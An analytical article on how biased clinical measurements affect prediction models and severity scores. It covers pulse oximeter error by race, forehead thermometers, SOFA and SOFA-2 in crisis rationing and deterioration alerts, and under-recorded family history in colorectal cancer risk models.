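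The same SpO2 reading carries a different risk in different groups, which matters to anyone building a prediction model. Wong and colleagues calculated that a patient has a 5% chance of hidden hypoxemia at an SpO2 of 94% for white patients, 95% for Asian patients and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients.

The Veterans Affairs data contain both kinds of error described in the previous section. The oximeter read 4.0 points too high on average in Black patients and 2.3 points too high in white patients. This 1.7-point difference is slightly above the range of 0.6 to 1.5 points that Martin and colleagues found when they measured skin color directly. The random error was much larger, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points in Black patients and 6.6 in white patients.

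The US Food and Drug Administration combines the two kinds of error in one figure, the square root of (average error² + standard deviation²), and clears a device only if this figure is no more than 2 to 3 points. In the Veterans Affairs data, it is about 8.3 for Black patients and 7.0 for white patients. The devices are probably more accurate than that, because saturation can change in the minutes between two readings and staff can enter a value or time wrongly. But a prediction model uses the recorded values, which include all of these errors.

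Some of the error persists from one reading to the next in the same patient. Valbuena and colleagues looked at 3,016 days on which a patient had two pairs of readings. When the second SpO2 was 92%, a white patient had a 2.7% chance of hidden hypoxemia if the first pair had agreed closely, and a 32.0% chance if the first SpO2 had been at least 2.5 points too high. For a Black patient with the same second reading and close agreement in the first pair, the chance was 12.9%, although the confidence interval was very wide, reaching 29%. A correction that adds one constant for each racial group would miss this variation between individuals.

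### Two models that differ only in the oxygen reading

Martins and colleagues tested how oximeter error affects a downstream model. They used BOLD, a public dataset that matches oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within five minutes, and kept pairs with both values between 70% and 100%. The final sample had 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients in US intensive care units, of whom 25,979 were white and 3,397 were Black.

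For each prediction task, they trained two models on the same records with the same settings, one using SaO2 and the other using SpO2. Both models also used about two dozen other inputs, including age, sex, other illnesses, blood pressure, breathing rate, laboratory values and SOFA scores, but not race. If a vital sign or laboratory value was missing, the researchers filled in the midpoint of the normal range.

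The models predicted three outcomes:

- death in hospital, which applied to 24.0% of the records
- a respiratory SOFA score of at least 1 in the next 24 hours (41.6%)
- a rise of at least 2 points in the total SOFA score (23.8%)

The researchers split the patients into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. They tried logistic regression and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost generally did better, so the results below are from XGBoost unless stated otherwise.

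Across all patients, the swap made very little difference. *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (Martins, 2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the full results. For death in hospital, AUROC was 0.728 with SaO2 and 0.726 with SpO2, and recall was 0.581 and 0.577. Neither difference was statistically significant. AUROC for the respiratory score fell from 0.774 to 0.769, a small but statistically significant difference.

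The differences were larger when the researchers grouped the records by the size of the oximeter's error. The table shows recall for the SaO2 model first and the SpO2 model second.

| SpO2 compared with SaO2 | Death in hospital | Respiratory SOFA of 1 or more | SOFA rise of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 points too low | 0.649 → 0.714 | 0.641 → 0.796 | 0.628 → 0.740 |
| Up to 3 points too low | 0.569 → 0.584 | 0.641 → 0.722 | 0.604 → 0.653 |
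| Less than 3 points too high | 0.553 → 0.551 | 0.619 → 0.625 | 0.636 → 0.637 |
| 3 or more points too high | 0.627 → 0.587 | 0.759 → 0.660 | 0.689 → 0.619 |

When the oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the SpO2 model missed four more of every hundred records from patients who died. But its accuracy, the share of all records it classified correctly, rose from 0.694 to 0.701. Inflated readings make all patients look healthier, so the model raises fewer false alarms about survivors, who are the majority. A hospital that checked only accuracy would conclude that the worse oxygen reading had improved the model. Logistic regression showed the same pattern, with recall falling from 0.669 to 0.638.

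Recall also fell among patients with hidden hypoxemia, from 0.722 to 0.663 for death in hospital and from 0.843 to 0.754 for the respiratory score. Yet for the respiratory score, the SpO2 model ranked these patients slightly better than the SaO2 model, with an AUROC of 0.775 versus 0.761. The fall in recall therefore came from predicted risks that were too low, as one would expect in theory from an offset.

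### Results by race

The evidence of harm to Black patients in particular is weak. Their mortality recall fell from 0.549 to 0.533, while recall for white patients stayed at about 0.58. Neither that fall nor the change in AUROC from 0.717 to 0.714 was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a gain of 0.5 percentage points to a loss of 3.8, so the data are consistent with no harm or with nearly four more missed deaths in every hundred.

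Martins and colleagues describe the differences for Black patients as not statistically significant, but in the thesis, recall for the respiratory score in this group fell from 0.672 to 0.652 (P < 0.01).

Several of the clearest losses were in other groups. For Asian patients, the F1 score for mortality (a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Mortality recall fell by three points for patients whose race was "other or unknown". Skin tone does not obviously explain why these groups would fare worse than Black patients. Chance may partly explain the losses, since only 115 of the Asian patients died and there were 60 comparisons across five groups, four performance measures and three outcomes. About three of those comparisons would reach the usual 5% significance level even if the swap had no effect.

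A racial difference would be hard to detect in these data because hidden hypoxemia was only one percentage point more common in Black patients (3.8%) than in white patients (2.8%). If recall falls by 6 points among affected patients, the extra cases lower recall for Black patients as a whole by only about 0.06 points. The rate of hidden hypoxemia is probably higher among patients who die, but it would have to be many times higher to produce a visible gap. Smaller oxygen measurement errors in other Black patients could add to the gap, although the overall results suggest that the models did not rely heavily on oxygen.

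The swap also barely changed the differences between racial groups. The largest gap between any two groups in the share of records flagged as likely to die was 12.9 percentage points with SpO2 and 12.7 with SaO2. Most of that gap must come from something other than the oximeter, such as real differences in illness or problems with other inputs.

### How the design affects the results

Grouping records by the oximeter's error automatically produces part of the pattern in the table. The same effect would appear with two equally accurate devices, A and B, whose random errors are independent of each other and unrelated to skin tone. If a model were trained on each device's readings, the B model would have lower recall in records where B reads at least 3 points higher than A, because the higher readings make those patients appear healthier and the model flags fewer of them. Selecting records where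 A reads higher would reverse the result.

The table shows much the same pattern. Recall for death fell by 4.0 points where the SpO2 was far too high and rose by 6.5 points where it was far too low. The experiment confirms that an inaccurate reading changes predictions for individual patients in the expected direction, but it can't show how much of the change is due to bias and how much to ordinary noise. Comparing groups defined in advance, ideally by measured skin tone, would avoid this problem. The racial groups were defined in advance, though not by measured skin tone, and their results were much less clear.

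Each model was also trained on the same kind of reading that it later received. This matches a hospital that trains a model on its own oximeter data, and it lets the SpO2 model adjust to the average error. This adjustment may explain why, in the table, recall hardly changed for records in which the SpO2 was less than 3 points too high.

A model trained on SaO2 and then given SpO2 could not adjust in this way, and the simulations by Luijken and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch would do more harm. Martins and colleagues did not test this, although they already had the SaO2 model and all the SpO2 readings they needed to do so.

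The SOFA scores probably made the two models more alike. The respiratory part of SOFA normally uses oxygen measured in arterial blood, so the SpO2 model may have received some accurate oxygen data through the score. If the score used SpO2 for some patients instead, the SaO2 model received some of the oximeter's error. In both cases the experiment would understate the effect of the swap. Lactate and breathing rate also reflect oxygen shortage, but most models used in practice would include them too.

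SOFA also supplied two of the three outcomes. An arterial measurement may predict a later respiratory score better than an oximeter reading does simply because that score is also based on arterial oxygen. This could explain why the swap affected predictions of the respiratory score more than predictions of death. Death in hospital is the more trustworthy test because it isn't scored from arterial oxygen.

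The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers compared the two models in each of the ten test sets and ran a paired t-test on the ten differences, as if these were independent. But each training set contained nine of the ten parts of the data, so any two shared eight. Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 correction for overlapping training sets would make the confidence intervals about 45% wider.

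With that rough adjustment, the loss of mortality recall is still clearly above zero (1.7 to 6.3 points) where the oximeter read at least 3 points too high. The loss of respiratory-score recall in Black patients is barely above zero (0.3 to 3.5 points), and the fall in the F1 score for Asian patients is no longer significant.

The recall figures also give extra weight to very sick patients with frequent blood tests. The median was two pairs per hospital stay, but the average was nearly five pairs per patient, so a minority of patients supplied many pairs. About 18% of the patients died, and they contributed 24% of the records.

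The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had reported calibration, the property that an offset should damage most, and had trained a model without any oxygen reading. If that model had an AUROC of about 0.72 for death, oxygen would add almost nothing to the other inputs. The small overall effect of the swap would then be weak evidence about models that depend more heavily on oxygen, such as bedside scores with only a few inputs.

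Finally, the experiment measures only how oximeter error affects the model's predictions. It does not show what would have happened to patients if the oximeters had been accurate, because clinicians had already treated them partly on the basis of SpO2. If a falsely high reading delayed treatment and the patient died, the death is in the data whether the model uses SpO2 or SaO2.

### The same experiment with thermometers

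Martins repeated the experiment with forehead thermometers, which estimate body temperature from the infrared radiation the skin emits. A 2022 study by Bhavani and colleagues of about 4,400 hospital patients with suspected infection had given reason to suspect bias. It found that forehead thermometers were less likely than oral thermometers to detect fever in Black patients, but not in white patients. The physical cause is less clear than for oximeters. A study of 65 healthy volunteers found no significant relation between skin pigmentation and how well the skin emits infrared radiation.

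Martins first tried to reproduce the fever result in one hospital's intensive-care data, using 530 pairs of forehead and oral temperatures, 67 from Black patients and 463 from white patients. Forehead readings showed fewer fevers than oral readings in Black patients at three of four temperature cut-offs, and more fevers in white patients at all four. These differences were in the same direction as those Bhavani and colleagues found, but the racial difference in missed fevers was not statistically significant at any cut-off.

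The reference for the twin models was a temperature from the mouth, esophagus or rectum within an hour of the forehead reading. The outcomes and methods were the same as in the oxygen experiment. Replacing the reference with the forehead reading produced almost no significant differences between the models. Grouping patients by race or by the size of the thermometer's error did not reveal a consistent effect. The models also did not differ significantly for patients with a *hidden fever*, who had a normal forehead reading but a reference above 38°C.

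These results are weak evidence that thermometer error is harmless. The sample had 2,662 pairs of readings from 1,328 patients, about a sixtieth as many pairs as the oxygen experiment. It included 116 Black patients, of whom 22 died and eight had a hidden fever. With those deaths split across ten test sets, each set has only about two, so missing one more would lower recall by about 50 percentage points. A patient's temperature can also change in the hour allowed between paired readings. The results fit the idea that a model with many inputs depends little on any one of them, but an experiment this small would probably have missed even a fairly large effect.

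### Models can partly infer race from vital signs

Neither model in the oxygen experiment received the patient's race. In theory, that should stop a model from learning a separate correction for each racial group, unless its other inputs reveal the patient's race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other inputs reveal race, using the eICU database, which also supplied most of the records in BOLD.

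One study selected 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients, matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Models predicted each patient's recorded race from four vital signs over the first 24 hours: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.74, meaning that it assigned a higher probability of being Black to a random Black patient than to a random white patient about three times in four. The effect remained in a smaller sample matched exactly on age, where the AUROC was 0.78.

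The oximeter supplied much of the information. A model with heart rate, breathing rate and SpO2 reached an AUROC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when Velichkovska and colleagues replaced SpO2 with saturation measured through an arterial line. Replacing arm-cuff blood pressure with arterial-line blood pressure made almost no difference (0.64 versus 0.63). How often staff took measurements provided little information, with an AUROC of 0.57.

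This is the clearest sign in these experiments that oximeter error carries information about race. The median SpO2 was 99% in Black patients and 98% in white patients, while their arterial saturations were almost identical, at 97.6% and 97.4%. Puzzlingly, a model given both measurements had an AUROC of 0.72, no better than with SpO2 alone, even though it could have worked out the oximeter's error for each patient.

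The oximeter cannot be the only source, because the models still reached 0.64 with arterial measurements alone. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that the severity score used for matching may mean different things in each group, or that doctors choose different patients for arterial lines. The matching was also imperfect, with a median age of 59 for Black patients and 63 for white patients. Among patients with heart failure, XGBoost did no better than chance, so the finding may not hold for all patients.

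With an AUROC of 0.74, the model is still often wrong about individual patients. Velichkovska and colleagues describe it as correct for about two in three. If that rate applied equally to both groups in a hospital with 100 Black and 900 white patients, the model would label 67 Black patients and 300 white patients as Black, so only 18% of the patients it labeled Black would be Black. A correction based on these labels would be much weaker than one based on recorded race.

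Training a model to predict death encourages it to infer a patient's race only if doing so improves its predictions. The model might then partly correct for oximeters that read too high in Black patients, or it might learn to reproduce differences in the care they received. Both remain possible when race is left out of the inputs, and they are harder to detect because there is no race coefficient to inspect.

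## Severity scores built from biased measurements

The models in the oxygen experiment also took SOFA scores as inputs. Intensive-care specialists designed SOFA in 1996 to describe organ failure, not to predict death, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. Hospitals and researchers now use it for both.

### How SOFA turns measurements into points

Each of the six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points. The liver is scored on bilirubin, clotting on the platelet count, circulation on blood pressure and the drugs that support it, and the brain on a bedside test of consciousness. The table shows the original cut-offs for the kidneys and lungs, as given in *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure*, a study of trauma patients. PaO2 is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, and FiO2 is the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which is 0.21 in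 an ordinary room.

| Points | Creatinine, mg/dL | PaO2/FiO2, mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.2 | 400 or more |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 | Below 400 |
| 2 | 2.0 to 3.4 | Below 300 |
| 3 | 3.5 to 4.9 | Below 200, on a ventilator |
| 4 | 5.0 or more | Below 100, on a ventilator |

Very low urine output also scores 3 or 4 kidney points. Only the worst value of the day counts, so random error tends to add points. The more often staff measure something, the more likely one reading is to cross a cut-off by chance.

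At the same kidney function, Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients. For example, a white patient might have a creatinine of 1.1 and a Black patient 1.2, even though their kidneys work equally well. The white patient gets no kidney points and the Black patient gets one. If their other organs add 5 points each, their totals are 5 and 6.

Adding 0.1 to a patient's creatinine changes the score only if the value is just below a cut-off, but many patients are near the first cut-off. Bradley, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, studied pneumonia patients at eight Kentucky hospitals. About a quarter of the white patients had a creatinine between 1.0 and 1.4, so adding 0.1 to everyone's value would move roughly one in sixteen white patients above that cut-off. The median was 1.0 in white patients and 1.1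 in Black patients, although more of the Black patients had kidney disease.

An oximeter that reads too high, by contrast, can lower a patient's SOFA score. When there is no arterial sample, software can estimate PaO2 from SpO2, as a Miami hospital system did in *Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score across Patients* (Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a patient breathing room air has a true saturation of 91%. A standard conversion formula gives a PaO2 of about 61, and dividing by 0.21, the fraction of oxygen in room air, gives a ratio of 290, which adds 2 points to the score. If the oximeter reads 92%, the estimated PaO2 rises to 64 and the ratio to 304, which adds only 1 point.

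Pulse oximeter readings are commonly off by one percentage point. *Pulse oximetry measurement error, occult hypoxemia, and organ dysfunction*, a 2026 conference abstract on 45,519 intensive-care admissions, reports that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation by an average of 1.76 percentage points in Black patients and 1.13 in white patients. White patients therefore also lose respiratory points on severity scores because of this error, but probably less often.

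A Black patient with both errors gains a kidney point and loses a respiratory point, so the total is correct even though two of its parts are wrong. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in 111,885 admissions to US intensive care. The median total was 4 for both Black and white patients, but the median kidney score was 1 for Black patients and 0 for white patients, and the median respiratory score was the reverse. Real differences in illness could also produce this pattern, since 20.4% of the Black patients and 11.9% of the white patients had a history of kidney disease.

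### Rationing by SOFA score

US states have plans, called crisis standards of care, for emergencies in which hospitals have more critically ill patients than beds or ventilators. Most plans rank patients by their expected chance of survival, which they estimate using SOFA, and give the highest priority to patients with the lowest scores. If SOFA makes Black patients look sicker than they are, they get lower priority than they should.

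*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) compared SOFA with LAPS2, a severity score that relies heavily on laboratory results, in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. Of these patients, 27,644 were Black. LAPS2 ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.68 for SOFA. But both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients, so better ranking was not enough to remove the bias.

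The AUROCs for each race would not have revealed the problem. Gershengorn and colleagues note that SOFA's AUROC in that study was 0.72 for Black patients and 0.67 for white patients, so SOFA ranked patients by risk more accurately among Black patients, even though it overstated their risk.

Ashana and colleagues then simulated a rationing scheme that wrongly denied the highest priority to 9.4% of all Black patients, or about 2,600 people. These patients made up 81.6% of the Black patients in the lower-priority categories, as one of the researchers explains in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores Could Divert Scarce Critical Care Resources*.

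Miller and colleagues applied three published rationing systems to their cohort from 118 hospitals. Their main result is that Black patients had 2% lower odds of death than white patients with the same SOFA score. That figure comes from an interaction term, which normally describes a change per SOFA point, so it probably understates the total gap. The death rates within the highest-priority group are easier to interpret.

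| System | SOFA for highest priority | Deaths in that group, Black and white patients | Black patients' admissions wrongly excluded in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0 to 5 | 2.7% and 3.8% | 15.6% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 4.0% and 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 4.6% and 5.7% | 6.5% |

The figures in the last column depend on a debatable definition of "wrongly". Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients by 2 points, which gave eligible Black and white patients about the same odds of death on average. In the Pennsylvania system, this adds all 2,601 admissions of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7. The published counts imply that 9.4% of those patients died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with the same scores, whom the system would also turn away.

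The difference is real but smaller than 2 points. In Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, the odds of death rose by about 38% for each point on the revised scale. At that rate, the gap between 9.4% and 11.1% corresponds to a little over half a point. Adjusting for hospital would probably widen the gap, but 15.6% still looks too high if the aim is to treat patients with equal risk equally.

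These are simulations, and according to Penn LDI, no hospital had needed to use its plan by early 2021. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* comes closest to a real test. Staff scored 498 intensive-care patients during a covid-19 surge in case rationing became necessary. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to be in the lowest priority group.

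That scoring system was also designed to save years of life, so SOFA may not be the only cause. Some plans lower the priority of patients with serious chronic illness, which can widen the racial gap. In Miller and colleagues' version of the Pennsylvania system, this rule lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients' admissions and 6.8% of white patients' admissions.

### How much of the error comes from creatinine

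When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from SOFA, the racial miscalibration shrank. Miller and colleagues examined each organ's score separately and also found signs of a problem with the kidney score. Black patients had lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score (odds ratio 0.91). At the same clotting score, they had higher odds (1.09). The other four components showed no significant difference.

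Some of the kidney effect may come from chronic kidney disease rather than measurement error. A patient with long-standing kidney disease might have a creatinine of 2.5 even when well, and SOFA gives that patient 2 points every time. The measurement is accurate, but it is a poor guide to the new illness. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, suggest that, more broadly, the same score may reflect a smaller change from the usual state in Black and Hispanic patients.

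Creatinine cannot explain everything, because a score that does not use it has the same problem. Sarkar and colleagues tested APACHE IVa on 122,919 intensive-care admissions and OASIS, a simpler score with no laboratory values, on 43,823. Both predicted too many deaths in every group, but the excess was larger for Black patients. Actual deaths as a share of predicted deaths were:

| Score | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
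|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa | 67% | 73% | 76% | 77% |
| OASIS | 67% | 64% | 81% | 95% |

Age is another likely cause. SOFA does not include it, and the Black patients in Miller and colleagues' cohort were on average 7.7 years younger than the white patients. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a 2025 study of 7,660 critically ill patients, found that each decade of age added as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points. At that rate, the age gap equals 2 points, the same as the change in cut-off that Miller and colleagues needed.

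The close match is partly luck, since the two studies covered different kinds of patients. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, the interaction moved from 0.98 to 0.99 but remained significant. APACHE IVa and OASIS include age but still overpredict deaths most in Black and Hispanic patients. In the 2025 study, adding age to SOFA improved its calibration for Black, Hispanic and white patients, but disparities remained.

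Decisions to limit treatment could also affect the racial difference, because patients who decline life support are more likely to die than others with the same score. In Miller and colleagues' data, 94.4% of Black patients and 90.3% of white patients received full treatment. The racial difference remained when the researchers excluded patients whose treatment was limited.

Oximeter error cannot explain why SOFA overestimates Black patients' deaths, because it lowers their scores and would make SOFA underestimate deaths. It may even offset some of the overestimation. If hospitals switched to unbiased oximeters and changed nothing else, some Black patients would gain respiratory points and SOFA would overestimate their risk slightly more. Miller and colleagues' result also held when they used only records with an arterial PaO2.

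The pattern varies between hospitals. Gershengorn and colleagues studied 20,045 hospital stays in Miami. Among patients without covid-19, SOFA underestimated deaths at low risk and overestimated them at moderate risk, in roughly the same way for Black and white patients. But among 629 patients about to go on a ventilator, when rationing would matter most, SOFA was worse at ranking non-Hispanic Black patients by risk of death (AUROC 0.719) than non-Hispanic white patients (0.871).

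### The same error in an alert

Under rationing, an inflated score lowers a patient's priority because patients with low scores go first. A deterioration alert instead directs care to patients with high scores. Suppose a hospital sends a rapid-response team to anyone with a score of 6 or more. The Black patient with a creatinine of 1.2 would get a visit, while the white patient with equally good kidneys would not. The patient most at risk of harm from this alert is one whose oximeter reads too high, which keeps the score at 5.

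Hospitals also use severity scores to compare their death rates with what the scores predict, so a score that predicts too many deaths could hide poor care. Sarkar and colleagues point out that an intensive-care unit with mostly Black patients would appear to perform better than one with mostly white patients, because the score predicted too many deaths among Black patients.

The direction of the error also varies between scores. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (Allen, Mataraso and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which the Emergency Severity Index, used to sort patients in emergency departments, underestimated how ill nonwhite patients were. Underestimating illness is more dangerous than overestimating it when a score is used to trigger alerts or decide who can wait.

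Allen and colleagues compared their machine-learning model with three established scores, using data from 28,460 intensive-care patients at one hospital. They measured for each method how the share of deaths it missed differed between white and nonwhite patients, which equals the difference in recall.

| Method | AUROC | Gap in missed deaths, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 0.78 | 1.6 |
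| APACHE | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| SAPS II | 0.66 | 3.8 |
| MEWS | 0.58 | 7.4 |

Only the gaps for SAPS II and MEWS were statistically significant. Hospitals use MEWS, an early-warning score, for alerts, so its 7.4-point gap matters. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which group had more missed deaths.

Allen and colleagues describe their model as unbiased, but the evidence for that is weak. The model's gap was almost the same as APACHE's. To reduce bias, they gave more weight in training to combinations of race and outcome that were rarer than expected within each age group, but this reduced the gap only from 2.3 points to 1.6. The research team also included employees of Dascena, the company that developed the model.

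They also put all nonwhite patients in one group, which could hide differences in a score's accuracy among those patients. On the same hospital's data, OASIS was nearly accurate for Asian patients but far off for Black and Hispanic patients. They counted 32% of patients as deceased, although their stated outcome was death in hospital. Sarkar and colleagues found death rates of 7% to 13% at this hospital, so many of the deaths may have happened after discharge.

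The seven pneumonia scores that Bradley and colleagues tested look fairer, mostly because the comparison used AUROC. In predicting death, six had similar AUROCs for Black and white patients, and the seventh had a higher AUROC for Black patients (0.873 versus 0.809). However, at the highest severity levels on two of the scores, more white patients than Black patients died, which is the same direction of error as with SOFA.

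### SOFA-2

Ranzani and colleagues published the first major revision of SOFA in October 2025, using data from 3.3 million admissions in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and predicts death in intensive care slightly better than the original (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.77). It still scores the kidneys partly on creatinine, but with different cut-offs. According to Lobo and colleagues, SOFA-2 has clearer instructions for separating chronic organ problems from new ones, which could reduce the points patients get for old kidney disease.

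The change to the respiratory score is larger. SOFA-2 accepts SpO2 divided by FiO2 when there is no arterial sample. *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited* lists the first two cut-offs as 300 or below for 1 point and 250 or below for 2 points. A patient whose FiO2 is 0.32 gets 1 point at an SpO2 of 96%, because 96/0.32 is 300, and none at 97%.

Oximeter error can still remove a point from the score, but it should do so less often, because one extra percentage point of SpO2 raises this ratio by only about 1%. The increase was about 5% in the earlier example, where software converted SpO2 to PaO2.

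Under the new rule, a patient breathing room air (FiO2 of 0.21) gets no points for any SpO2 above 63%, because the ratio is then above 300. The earlier patient with a saturation of 91% would get no points from the oximeter reading, whether or not it was accurate. An arterial sample showing a PaO2 of 61 would give the same patient 1 point, so the score depends on whether a doctor ordered the test.

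Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* that the developers of SOFA-2 did not check its performance by race, sex or age. Ellen and colleagues checked it in 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. They fitted a single curve to convert scores into risks of death and calculated a calibration intercept for each group. An intercept of zero is ideal, and a negative one means the score predicts too many deaths.

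SOFA-2 did not overestimate deaths more in Black patients than in white patients (calibration intercepts of −0.10 and −0.18). The intercept varied much more by age, from −0.44 at ages 18 to 44 to 0.39 at 75 and over. SOFA-2 also ranked the risk of death somewhat less accurately among patients whose main language was not English (AUROC 0.73 versus 0.77).

We cannot yet conclude that the revision removed the racial bias. Ellen and colleagues did not calculate the original SOFA for the same patients, so the hospital or the period could explain the result. Race was also unknown for 14.3% of patients, and 14.1% of them died, about twice the overall rate. This group had 1,293 deaths, compared with 349 among patients recorded as Black. If Black patients were over- or under-represented in this group, the true gap could be quite different.

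Switching to SOFA-2 also affects models that use the score as an input. In one large US database, Ranzani and colleagues found that 40% of patients had a lower total under SOFA-2 than under the original SOFA, 11% had a higher total and 49% had the same total. A model trained on the original scores would therefore underestimate risk for many patients if a hospital gave it SOFA-2 scores without retraining it. Lobo and colleagues recommend that hospitals and researchers calculate both scores during the transition.

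## Incomplete and unevenly recorded medical histories

Much of a patient's history reaches a prediction model only if somebody asked about it, ordered a test or wrote it down, and a gap in the record often looks the same as good health.

### A family history that predicted cancer in only one group

Having a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer raises a person's risk of the disease, so doctors use family history to decide who needs early screening. Zink and colleagues studied family history as a model input in a cohort recruited between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centers in twelve southeastern US states. Their sample was 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer, 69% of whom were Black. Participants reported whether each parent and full sibling had ever had cancer, and which type.

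Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer less often than White participants (5.9% versus 8.4%) and answered "don't know" more often (7.2% versus 4.4%). The main analysis counted "don't know" as no family history. Yet over the next ten years, Black participants developed the disease slightly more often (1.5% versus 1.3%), even though they were younger on average.

Among White participants, the age-adjusted odds of colorectal cancer were 1.74 times as high for those who reported a family history as for those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so reported family history was of almost no use in predicting their risk.

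Zink and colleagues then built two models with the same standard inputs, such as age, sex, past screening and smoking. One had no information about race. The other added a term for Black race and an interaction term, which let the weight on family history differ between the groups. The table shows the odds each model assigned, relative to an otherwise identical White participant with no reported family history. (The article's text describes some of these ratios as percentages, so that an odds ratio of 1.80 becomes "1.80% higher odds" when it means 80% higher.)

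| | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race underestimated cancer risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration in both groups. It also changed who was in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, raising the percentage who were Black from 66.1% to 74.4%. AUROC among Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611.

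Most of the change in who ranked highest must come from the general race term, because the interaction affects only the 7% of participants who reported a family history. The general term doesn't change the order within the group, so the group's AUROC barely changes.

For people with a reported family history, the adjustment works in the opposite direction. The model with race gives a Black participant 22% lower odds than a matching White participant, while the model without race gives both the same odds. If the weak association in Black participants was partly due to chance, the model with race gives Black people with a reported family history too little priority for screening.

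### What under-recording can explain

Zink and colleagues call under-reporting of family history "an important and robust contributor" to their results, but simple arithmetic suggests it can't be the main one.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people truly have a family history, and that it doubles their risk of cancer from 2% to 4%. They will have 40 cancers, and the other 9,000 people will have 180. If the records include only half of the family histories, the 500 people with a recorded history will have 20 cancers, which is still 4%. The remaining 9,500 will have 200 cancers, or 2.1%. The observed risk ratio therefore falls from 2.0 to about 1.9.

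Even if the records captured almost none of the family histories, the ratio would stay above 1.8. Everyone with a recorded history has one, so the risk in that group would not change. The group without a recorded history is much larger, and the unrecorded histories are too few to raise its average risk by more than a tenth. Under-recording could therefore explain only part of the general race term in the model, where the odds for Black participants without a reported history were 38% higher. Zink and colleagues attribute that difference to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care.

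False reports would weaken the association much more, because they put people at ordinary risk into the group with a recorded history. A participant might, for example, mistake a parent's stomach cancer for colorectal cancer. But these errors would have to be very common. If 10% of Black participants truly had a family history, and it mattered as much for them as for White participants, about half of the reported histories would have to be wrong to bring the odds ratio down to 1.29, the top of the confidence interval.

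Chance probably exaggerated the difference between the groups. The published rates and intervals imply only about 50 cancers among Black participants with a reported family history and about 40 among White participants with one. The interaction term was 0.56, but its confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.87, so the true difference could be far smaller than 1.74 versus 0.98. Even a ratio of 0.87 would be a larger drop than under-recording could cause in the example.

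Screening is another possible explanation for the racial difference, but it seems unlikely. People who know about a family history may have more colonoscopies, during which doctors remove growths before they turn into cancer. For this to explain the difference, Black participants with a known family history would need to have had more protective screening after enrollment than White participants did, and other studies have found lower screening rates among Black patients.

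The result held when Zink and colleagues added education, income and health insurance to the model, when they treated "don't know" answers as a separate category or as "yes", and when they changed the definition of the cancer outcome. These checks make it less likely that confounding or coding choices explain the result. They do not test whether the reported histories were true, which would require the relatives' medical records.

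Under-recording can still do serious harm even when it barely changes the risk ratio. If a clinic in the example offered early screening to everyone with a recorded family history, it would reach 40 of the 220 patients who later develop cancer (18% recall) if records were complete, but only 20 (9%) if half of the family histories were missing. The clinic would have to ask patients about their relatives to identify the other 20, since a race term raises the predicted risk of everyone in the group equally and so can't distinguish them from the rest.

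### Patients whom nobody tested

Missing laboratory tests can corrupt both a model's input and its label. Suppose developers want to predict serious infection, using the white blood cell count as a feature and a positive blood culture as the label. If no doctor orders either test, software commonly fills in a normal cell count and records the patient as uninfected. The model then trains on these values, though both might be wrong.

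Evaluating the model on the same records also hides the mistake. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 who are infected, and doctors test 90 of the infected patients in group A and 60 in group B. A model that predicts an average risk of 9% in group A and 6% in group B will look calibrated on average in both, although the true rate is 10% in each. If the model gives a low risk to one of the 40 untested infected patients in group B, the evaluation counts that as a correct prediction.

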